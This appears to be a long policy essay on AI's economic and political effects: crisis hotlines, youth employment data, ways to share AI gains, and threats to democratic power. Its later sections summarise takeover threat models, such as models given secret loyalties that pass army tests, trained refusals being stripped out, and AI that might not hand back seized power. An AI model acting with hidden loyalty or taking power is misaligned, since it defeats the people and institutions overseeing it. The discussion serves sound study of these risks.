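Hotlines have helped in earlier crises when both sides wanted to talk. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important messages, and in 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a direct teletype link. They used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Johnson told Moscow that American planes were flying to the ship's aid, so that Soviet commanders would not misread the flight as an intervention in the war.

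China has often chosen not to answer American calls during a crisis. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador struggled for hours to reach senior officials, although the two countries' presidents had agreed on a hotline in 1998. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese leaders may stay silent to show anger, or because they want to agree on a position before talking.

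A message also has to be believable. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese power companies. The United States would say it was an accident, but it would say the same if the attack were deliberate. In Fearon's model, assurances that are this easy to give may change nothing. The United States would be more convincing if it also sent technical details that let Chinese engineers identify and block the agents, because a deliberate attacker would want to keep those details secret.

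Miles Brundage warns in the Perry World House collection that hotlines could be too slow for a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another before people understand what is happening. He compares this to the 2010 stock market flash crash. A channel for AI incidents may therefore need to carry automatic alerts as well as calls between officials, and those alerts must reach the people who operate the weapons. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. President Yeltsin then opened the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

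## How could the gains be shared, and would sharing them keep societies stable?

Even if AI never causes a war, it could weaken a country's institutions if the owners of AI grow rich while many other people lose work or income. This concern assumes that AI divides people into winners and losers, and that losers on this scale turn against the political system. There is still little evidence for the first assumption, while historians and economists have studied the second for longer.

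### Who is gaining and losing in late 2026

The best American data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide job losses linked to AI up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations was thus about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

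Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell mainly in jobs where AI tends to do a task outright, and among young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained jobs in occupations where people learn mainly by practice.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) doubt that AI is responsible, because vacancies in exposed jobs peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counter such explanations by pointing out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology companies. But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they accept that it shrinks when they control for education, that some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

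French data show a similar pattern. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The number of young people leaving permanent jobs also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively. With the larger declines, a firm that used to hire 20 young workers a year and lose 20 would hire about 14 and lose about 15. Its staff would hardly shrink, but it would hire about six fewer young people each year. *Generative AI*, the October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that produced these figures, found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

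The link to AI is weaker in Canada. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, compared employment in jobs that AI might replace, jobs it might assist and jobs it might barely affect. Employment grew at similar rates in all three groups between November 2022 and December 2025. Among workers under 30, employment grew by only about 5%, again with no significant difference between the groups. The exception was programming, where the number of workers under 30 stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 rose. Canada also had a surge of immigration and a trade dispute with the United States in these years, which makes any effect of AI harder to isolate.

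Researchers at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, while workers in those occupations lost or left their jobs about as often as others. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in their unemployment to weak hiring. If AI is contributing in all three countries, it is mainly by making it harder to get hired. This matters for policy because these people never had a job, and most programmes for displaced workers help people who have lost one.

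The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that existing studies can't determine AI's total effect, because little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of it. In early 2026, 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but Genre and Parpais (2026) report that only 31% of those users had seen productivity gains.

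Workers' share of income has fallen, as pessimists expected. American employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. A change of one percentage point in the share amounts to more than $300 billion a year.

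AI probably explains only part of this, because the share was already falling in the 2000s, when economists blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of dominant companies. Pay can still rise when workers' share of output falls. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). If workers' share had fallen from 50% to 49.5% over that year, their real pay per hour would still have risen by about 1%. That productivity growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so AI has not yet produced a visible surge in productivity across the economy.

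### Do economic shocks destabilise politics?

In the winter of 1830, English farm labourers smashed threshing machines, burned barns and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Threshing by hand had given them work in the months when other work was scarce. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage Against the Machines*, measured the spread of the machines by searching newspapers for farm advertisements that mentioned them. About 26% of parishes with such advertisements had riots, compared with about 14% of the others.

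Richer farmers might have bought machines in places that were already tense, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Heavy soils suit wheat, the grain that the machines threshed best, and a parish's soil doesn't depend on its politics. Parishes with heavy soils had more machines and more riots. There were fewer riots where labourers could find other work nearby, and more where landowners had enclosed the common land.

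The government hanged 19 people and transported almost 500 to Australia. But the riots may also have helped bring about reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, found that English constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and the Great Reform Act followed a year later. Unrest can therefore force institutions to correct an error and is not always a sign that they are failing, but the people who protest can suffer greatly.

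Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied a more modern shock, competition from Chinese imports, in *Importing Political Polarization?*. They used China's sales to eight other rich countries to separate China's growing strength as an exporter from changes in American demand. Between 2000 and 2016, American counties more exposed to this competition moved towards Republican presidential candidates. In congressional elections, exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and exposed areas without one became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. In a separate note on the 2016 election, they calculated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have chosen Hillary Clinton if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Donald Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a modest shift in votes would have changed the result.

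Robots are a closer parallel to AI than imports are. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) used surveys from 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to robots from the jobs that person would probably have held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots. They did not rely on people's current jobs because a worker pushed out of a factory by a robot may now drive a taxi. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for their views on immigration and tradition. Comparisons between regions missed much of this because winners and losers often live in the same place.

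These studies show that economic losses can change politics, but they are an uncertain guide to AI. Each compares people or places hit harder with others hit less, so none can measure an effect that reaches a whole country at once. The shock from AI may also differ in size. Imports from China cost the United States roughly 2 million jobs over about 12 years, less than 2% of all jobs. If losses that small changed elections, AI could have a much larger effect, but there are not yet comparable job losses from AI to measure.

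AI may also hurt different people than earlier automation did. Mehdi and Frenette found that jobs exposed to AI in Canada were more likely to be permanent and well paid, with pensions. Translators and programmers mostly live in cities with other employers, which should make it easier to find new work, as nearby jobs did for the labourers of 1830. But other employers won't help if AI affects most office jobs at once. Educated people who lose their prospects also know how to organise and which influential people to contact.

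In an open order, people who have lost out use elections to make others listen, so votes for a radical party don't by themselves mean that a society is unstable. Institutions are in danger when the winners of one election won't accept defeat at the next, or when governments can't deliver what they promised.

Several studies suggest that compensation helps prevent such reactions, though this is harder to establish. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) found that American areas with more trade-related layoffs turned against President Bush in 2004, but less so where the government had approved more of the affected workers for training and income support. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2019) linked cuts in British welfare benefits to support for leaving the European Union, and concluded that Remain might have won without the cuts. *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (Fetzer, 2020) found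 that poor monsoons stopped leading to more insurgent violence in India after the government guaranteed rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year. The Indian programme offered jobs as well as money, so this result doesn't show that cash alone would have worked.

### Taxes, transfers and tax competition

Governments already share gains by taxing income and paying for pensions, schools and benefits. AI could weaken this system if it moves income from wages to profits, because most countries tax wages more heavily. If 5% of American income, about $1.6 trillion, moved from wages taxed at 25% to profits taxed at 15%, the government would lose about $160 billion a year while more people needed its help.

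Governments could share the gains by raising taxes on profits, but companies can avoid some of the tax by moving profits to low-tax countries. A developer might sell its patents and software to a subsidiary in one of these countries, then pay the subsidiary to use them, which reduces its taxable profit at home. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2023) estimates that multinational companies shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. Countries that want to keep investment therefore have a reason to cut their own rates, and the average corporate tax rate has fallen from about 40% in 1980 to less than 24%.

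Tax competition is a commitment problem much like the race to build AI. Most governments would be better off if all kept their rates up, but each gains by slightly undercutting its neighbours. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for multinational companies with annual revenue above €750 million. If a subsidiary pays only 5%, the parent company's home country can collect the remaining 10 percentage points, and if that country declines, other countries where the company operates can collect them.

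A 15% minimum tax reduces companies' incentive to move profits to low-tax countries but does not remove it. Moving $100 billion of profit from a country that charges 25% to one that charges 5% saves a company $20 billion without the minimum and $10 billion with it. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from most of the top-up charges that enforce the minimum, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum tax. Countries can still apply the minimum to profits reported within their borders, but the exemption covers the companies most likely to earn large profits from AI.

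The United States can act alone more easily than other countries can. Its frontier developers need American staff, investors and data centres, and it taxes some of its companies' foreign profits. A country such as Chile may have millions of AI users but almost no AI profit to tax. It could tax sales to its residents instead, but the American government treats such taxes as discrimination against American companies. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

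American states also compete for data centres. Virginia's sales tax exemption for them cost the state about $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Some of this lost revenue may be unnecessary, because in the Carnegie model, losing state tax incentives lowers the value of a typical site by only about 3%, less than a one-year delay does. A state that approved grid connections quickly could perhaps charge full tax and still attract developers.

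### Help for people who lose work

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that governments should slow job losses and support people who lose their jobs. He proposes wage insurance, tax breaks for employers who keep their staff, training grants and better statistics. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would also provide a long-term income for a large part of the workforce, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using frightening forecasts as marketing. But these taxes would fall on Anthropic too, which makes the proposal less self-serving than a safety rule the company already meets.

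Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a worse-paid job. Under an American programme for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade, the government replaced half the lost pay for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $38,000 would have received $6,000 a year and reached the limit after 20 months. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers just above and below the minimum age. The insured workers went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the programme's cost.

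One country can adopt wage insurance alone, because it gives workers no reason to move abroad. But it wouldn't help graduates who can't find a first job, who appear to be the most affected group in the American and French data. Tax breaks for keeping staff could make that problem worse. French firms are already losing fewer young workers, which leaves fewer openings, and a reward for retention would reduce turnover further. A subsidy for hiring people under 30 would fit the evidence better, although some firms would collect it for people they meant to hire anyway.

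### Owning a share

If AI moves income from workers to owners, another response is to make more people owners. Governments can do this through individual accounts or a public fund. A 2025 American law puts $1,000 in an investment account for every child born from 2025 through 2028. At a 7% annual return, this grows to about $3,400 by age 18, and at 15% to about $12,400. The account would grow faster if AI made companies much more profitable, but neither sum would replace a career's earnings. Families can also add up to $5,000 a year, so the children of richer parents will probably end up with much more.

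In a public fund, the government owns the shares and either spends the income or pays it out. Norway has invested its oil revenue this way and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Alaska puts at least a quarter of its oil royalties into a fund and has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the Alaskan dividend did not reduce overall employment, though it increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

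Any country with savings can buy shares on the world market without needing permission, and doing so gives companies no reason to leave. A fund that does this is therefore less vulnerable to tax competition than a profit tax. Countries without savings would have to borrow or raise taxes first. A government that demanded free shares from developers would face the same threat of relocation as one that taxed their profits. One that bought shares in only a few AI companies could lose badly if it chose the wrong ones. A government that owns a large part of a developer also profits when the developer moves fast, which may make it a less careful regulator.

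### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies sign a binding contract to give away part of any extraordinary profit they later make from AI. Signing early costs a company little, since no company knows yet whether it will ever earn that much, and it could win goodwill from staff and governments.

The paper illustrates the idea with a scale that works like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the slice of profit within its bracket. The brackets depend on profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. For a company whose profit is 2% of world output, and with world output at about $120 trillion, the calculation is:

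| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$2,400 billion** | **$250.8 billion** |

The company would owe 0.209% of world output, or about 10.5% of its profit. That is more than rich countries give in aid each year. It comes to about $31 for each person alive, or about $310 for each of the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day.

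No company has come close to such profits. Saudi Aramco earned $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest annual profits ever, and would have owed about $0.6 billion under the clause. The clause is therefore insurance against an extreme outcome and would do nothing about a moderate one, such as twenty companies each earning $100 billion while employing fewer people.

A single company can adopt the clause without waiting for any government. But its investors would keep less of the largest possible profits than investors in a rival that had not signed, and this disadvantage would matter more as such profits became more likely. Signing would cost a company least early on, when no one yet has much reason to insist on it.

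A company's promise to share extreme profits may be harder to keep than to make. In 2019 OpenAI limited its early investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with the rest going to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it removed the limits as part of a restructuring, and the non-profit received about 26% of the shares. That stake was worth more than $100 billion, but in the extreme case that the original promise covered, it would be worth much less than what the non-profit gave up. A company that earned 2% of world output could afford very good lawyers to contest its obligations, and governments might depend on its services too heavily to enforce them.

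### Sharing between countries

National policies for sharing the gains don't reach workers who lose income when the gains go to other countries. If a British bank replaces a call centre in Manila with an American company's AI model, the savings go to Britain and the United States, while the Philippine economy loses the wages. The Philippine government can't tax either company's gain.

Benefits can cross borders as money, cheap services, shares or public compute. Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", for example, would reserve 10% of the equity for all countries that respected its limit on training runs. Such sharing also gives outsiders a reason to accept limits on the pace of AI development, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did for limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

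A rich country can share its gains without waiting for others to agree, but each would prefer others to pay, since all of them benefit from a more stable world. Past efforts to share have fallen short. In 1970, rich countries accepted a United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but in 2024 they gave 0.33%. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the COVAX programme planned to deliver 2 billion vaccine doses in 2021, but rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and COVAX delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022.

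AI services could be easier to share than vaccines, because serving one more user costs far less than training the model and hardly delays anyone else. A developer could give poor countries free access to basic medical or teaching models at little cost to itself, though this access wouldn't replace an income.

The instruments differ in how much they depend on other countries:

| Instrument | Can one country or company adopt it alone? | Who is likely to miss out |
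|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | Partly, because companies can move profits abroad | People in countries with no AI companies |
| Wage insurance | Yes, if it can raise the money | People who never get a first job |
| Public fund or capital accounts | Yes, by buying shares on the open market | Countries with no savings to invest |
| Windfall clause | Yes, though investors may prefer a rival without one | Everyone, if profits are large but not extreme |
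| International benefit sharing | Yes, but each donor gains if others pay instead | Countries with little to offer in return |

### Slower development and fairer sharing are separate aims

Supporters of pacing often argue that it would give workers and governments time to adapt. Suppose AI eliminates 10% of jobs, and each year the economy can move up to 1% of the workforce into new jobs.

| Time over which the jobs disappear | Highest share of workers without a job because of AI |
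|---|---|
| 20 years | 0% |
| 10 years | 0% |
| 5 years | 5% |
| 2 years | 8% |

The number of jobs lost is the same in every row, but the strain on benefits and politics differs greatly. An extra 5% is about what the financial crisis of 2007–08 added to American unemployment. Pace matters most when jobs disappear faster than people can move into new ones, so the case for slowing down depends on a speed of job loss that has not yet appeared in the data.

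Slowing frontier development might also do little for workers at first. In the French survey, 38% of firms named a lack of uses as the main obstacle to doing more with AI. They still have plenty to learn about existing models and would keep reorganising work around them during a pause. A government that wanted to slow job losses directly would have to target adoption, through employment law or taxes, and would give up some productivity. Amodei would accept that loss because he expects gains from AI to make up for it.

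A slow transition doesn't by itself ensure that people share in the gains. *Engels' Pause* (Allen, 2009) estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. That period was much longer than anyone proposes to delay AI, and for most of it the extra income went mainly to owners of capital. Wages caught up later in the nineteenth century, as investment grew and workers gained unions and votes.

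Productivity gains haven't produced as much leisure as people once expected. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes suggested that people might work 15 hours a week within a century. Dasdan calculates that American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, while yearly hours per worker fell by only about a fifth from 1929 to 2000. He argues that competition is the cause, because a firm that cuts hours loses customers to one that expands, even if all firms and workers would be better off with shorter hours. But his model builds in much of this result by fixing the market's total revenue, so that a firm can expand only by taking sales from rivals. Many people may also have preferred higher pay to more free time. Still, the history gives little reason to think that a slower pace would share the gains by itself.

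Even a country with a generous public fund could suffer if jobs vanished in two years, because courts, schools and job centres can't expand as fast as a fund can send out payments.

### Dependence on whoever pays

Workers have some bargaining power because they can withhold labor that their employers need. People who live on payments from a government or company may have nothing to withhold, and the payer can reduce the money or attach conditions to it. Critics of basic income therefore worry that it would meet people's basic needs but make them easier to control.

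Alaska's experience gives some support to this worry. The state's constitution protects the capital in its oil fund, but an ordinary law sets the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the cut.

One reply is to give people property instead of payments. A government finds it harder to take shares from millions of private accounts than to pass a smaller budget, although Argentina did take over its citizens' private pension accounts in 2008. Another is for people to receive income from a national fund, their own savings and local government, so that no single payer can cut off all of it. Governments could also write the size of the payment, and not just the fund, into the constitution.

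Defenders of transfers add that workers already depend on employers. An unconditional income can reduce that dependence by letting someone refuse a bad job. In an American experiment partly funded by Sam Altman, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that those with the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours less a week than those with the smaller one. They did not stop working, but they knew the money would end, and jobs were still available.

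Amodei thinks that purpose ultimately matters more than income, and that policy can only give society time to find new sources of purpose. Many retired people live well on transfers, but they have usually had a working life and still get respect for it, unlike a 22-year-old who has never found a job.

Broad support among voters protects a transfer best. Governments seldom cut pensions sharply, because pensioners vote in large numbers and other people expect to receive pensions later. A payment to everyone would have even more supporters, but they could protect it only if citizens kept enough political leverage to influence the government.

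## How does each path change who holds political power?

Citizens can influence governments partly because governments need soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to earn taxable income. If AI did these jobs, people could lose power in two ways. In a seizure, a few people deliberately use AI to take control, perhaps within days. In an erosion, institutions that no longer depend on people gradually stop serving them, without anyone planning to take power. Either could happen without the other, and they call for different safeguards.

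### Seizing power with few followers

Would-be dictators have always needed help. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, but civil servants ignored his orders, workers across Germany went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Some soldiers held back, and 190 legislators got in and voted unanimously to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it.

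Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. A coup now needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plan.
2. AI will eventually be able to do these people's work, including fighting, hacking, planning and administration.
3. A few people could make the AI serve them alone.
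4. Nobody else would be able to stop them in time.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways to make AI serve a few people. A president or general could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. A developer could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it passed the army's tests but followed the developer's orders once the army relied on it. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for cyberattacks, weapons design and political strategy. An elected leader trying to stay in office could most easily use open loyalty, while a company executive would probably need secrecy or exclusive access.

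AI cannot yet replace the people who drive tanks and guard parliaments, and few coups have succeeded in rich, long-established democracies. But armies have a strong reason to automate if their rivals do, and a few loyal units have often been enough for a coup when the rest of the army waited to see who would win.

An AI model might also refuse to take part, much as an officer can refuse an illegal order. Developers already train models to refuse to help with serious crimes. But whoever controls the training can remove these refusals, and developers keep some versions without them for testing. A plotter would also have reason to hesitate, because an AI system able to take over a country might not hand the power back. That risk would deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and cause both a dictatorship and a loss of control over the AI.

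The chance of stopping the plotters depends mainly on how far ahead their AI is. If others had similar models within a few months, they could use them to uncover the plan or defend their own computer systems. Recursive self-improvement could make the gap much larger, especially if a company used its best models only internally and outsiders didn't know what those models could do.

### Losing power without a coup

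Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them and no AI system sought power. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because none of them can function without human work and thought.
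3. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems spread from one part of society to another. A rich industry can buy political influence, for example, and use it to become richer.
6. If the economy, culture and the state all drift away from human interests, people could permanently lose the ability to influence events, and perhaps even to survive.

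Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI. A company that insists on human oversight loses customers to one that lets AI make decisions faster, and a government that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind one that uses AI instead. Each decision to automate may make sense for the person who makes it.

States have often given rights to people they needed something from. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, after years of drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. Governments also have to consider what their security forces will tolerate. In October 1989, East German forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Kulveit and colleagues warn that automated police and surveillance could detect and stop protests before they put any pressure on a government. Laws could also become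 so complex that citizens would need AI to understand them.

Elections could continue throughout this process. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them, and accept its answers because they could no longer judge them. People might even become richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, automated businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

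They also doubt that redistribution would solve the problem, because people would come to depend on government payments just as the government stopped depending on their taxes.

### Would the owners of AI lose power too?

Davidson thinks this argument better explains how most people could lose power than how everyone could. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people own the companies that use AI, so if workers lose their wages, the income goes to these owners and not to the machines. The few dozen people who run the leading companies and states also have strong reasons to keep control. Truthful AI advisers would warn them of the danger, and because the group is so small, its members could probably reach an agreement. He guesses that, if AI does what its makers intend, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a disaster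 caused by AI with the wrong goals.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied with historical examples in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of them had little part in the new wealth. Kings had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Ownership and office therefore don't guarantee lasting control. But the aristocrats and kings lost power to other people, such as manufacturers, ministers and voters, so their decline is better evidence that AI could change which people rule than that it could leave nobody in charge.

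Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out resistance that could slow it, such as strikes, new political movements and changes in public opinion. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, possibly before it happens. This makes a quiet loss of power less likely, but he thinks the conflict over AI's arrival could itself be extremely disruptive. His historical examples are imperfect analogies because striking workers in the past could stop production, which would be harder if AI did their jobs.

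Davidson adds that people can respond to a slow problem as it develops, with more knowledge and better AI than they have now. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that voting, protest and public debate are themselves at risk. The disagreement depends mainly on whether people would notice their loss of influence while they could still reverse it.

AI use is a poor measure of this loss. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer who lets AI write all of her code may gain control over her life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, also distinguishes deferring to AI from being disempowered by it. It treats taking an AI model's advice as disempowering if doing so distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to judge or act against their own values. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of output produced by AI,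 the complexity of laws and the role of AI in the security forces.

The United States government still depends heavily on its people's income. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided about 84% of its revenue, and corporate taxes about 11%. Pensioners have political influence even when they pay little tax, but they won their benefits in a society that needed their work.

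### What oil states can teach

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) attributes the loss of this dependence on ordinary people to money. Drago and Laine compare advanced AI to oil because it needs a great deal of capital, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and it could bring them revenue without much help from ordinary people. Governments and companies would then have less reason to pay for schools, roads or welfare. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when government revenue starts to look like an oil state's. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

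Political scientists call a country that lives on such income a rentier state. The best-known research on how it affects democracy is by Michael Ross. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that reliance on oil exports went with less democracy, and not only in the Middle East. He tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each:

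- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people demand less of them.
- They can spend more on police and soldiers.
- Oil can make a country rich without the social changes, such as wider education, that usually help democracy develop.

The first two would apply directly to a government that lived on AI revenue. The link between taxes and democracy is not certain, though. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found that heavy taxation there had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy.

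Later work narrowed the finding. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reports that no country with high oil and gas income had made a successful transition to democracy since 1960. It also cites a statistical review of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. But the most reliable result is that oil helps existing autocracies survive. Its effect on democracies is unsettled. Some studies found that it stabilises them, some found no effect, and others found that it can bring them down in poorer countries. Researchers also disagree about why oil has these effects.

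Several studies dispute the claim that oil wealth hinders democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) followed countries over time and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and freedom. *Oil and Democracy in Russia* (Treisman) found that even large increases in mineral income hardly change the political system in countries that already have an oil industry. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning, who found that oil-rich countries in Latin America had been more democratic than their neighbours. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) mentions that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies despite being major producers.

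Some of this disagreement comes from how oil wealth is measured. Ross's claim concerns countries with high oil income per person, and Indonesia and Mexico produce a lot of oil but have only modest income from it per person because their populations are large. Timing also matters, because Ross thinks oil became harmful to democracy only around the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to collect most of the profits. If he is right, the political effects of AI revenue will depend on how much of it goes to the government.

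Norway is the main counterexample. It came sixteenth, one place above Iran, in Ross's 2001 ranking by fuel exports as a share of the economy. But Norway had been a stable democracy for more than 60 years before it found large oil fields in 1969. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who also credits a capable and largely uncorrupt civil service, working courts and an active press. They cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

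This is encouraging for today's established democracies, which would also have strong institutions before the new revenue arrived. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and its other industries still need workers. Its government also relies on human soldiers and officials, as even Saudi Arabia's does. Advanced AI could end a government's dependence on all of these at once, and no oil state has experienced that.

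The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that the threat of revolt makes some rulers spend money on their people. They use this to explain differences like the one between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two dictatorships that had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year from 1995 to 2014. From 1971 to 2010, Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births to 9, while Equatorial Guinea reduced infant deaths only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine think surveillance and armed drones could make revolts hopeless, so even the incentive that helped Oman's people might disappear.

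### How competition and central control change the danger

Competition makes it harder for one group to have exclusive access to the best AI. It also lets a government buy from several suppliers, which helps guard against secret loyalties. Suppose each developer has an independent 10% chance of having secretly made its model loyal to a plotter. If one developer supplied all of an army's AI, the chance that a plotter controlled all of it would be 10%. With five equal suppliers, the chance that at least three had supplied disloyal models would be less than 1%, and those models might well be loyal to different people. But the chance that at least one supplier's model was disloyal would be about 41%, and even a fifth of an army could do a lot of damage.

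Rivalry between states could make it easier for someone to seize power at home. A country that automates its forces quickly to keep up with an enemy may give its leaders machines that carry out any order. It also has less time to test whether those machines will follow the constitution or serve a particular person.

Competition also makes erosion more likely, because anyone who keeps people in charge may lose to someone who doesn't. Davidson, trying to make the strongest case for total erosion, assumes about 20 frontier companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms that adapt models for customers. In his scenario, people choose AI that flatters them, and cautious people's share of wealth and influence shrinks because they start fewer AI companies. An agreement to stop would be much harder to reach among that many competitors than among a few dozen leaders.

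A central project would have no close rival, so it could resist this pressure and leave some decisions to people even if that was slower or more expensive. But its leaders would have exclusive access to its AI from the start, and anyone who captured the project would control the most powerful AI in existence. Ownership by several governments would make capture harder, though less so if one of them could outvote the rest, as the United States could in many decisions under Forethought's Intelsat plan.

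A state-owned project could also send its profits directly to the government, as the oil nationalizations of the 1970s did. If AI has the same political effects as oil, private ownership with ordinary corporate taxes might be safer for democracy than public ownership. The risk would then be that a few company owners become more powerful than the government.

Limits on the pace of development could keep several independent developers in the field and closer together in capability. A long delay in release would make it easier to seize power through exclusive access to advanced AI, whereas a cap on training or capability would also restrict the systems companies have internally. Pacing wouldn't stop erosion, though it would give voters and legislatures more time to notice it.

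### The Pentagon and Anthropic

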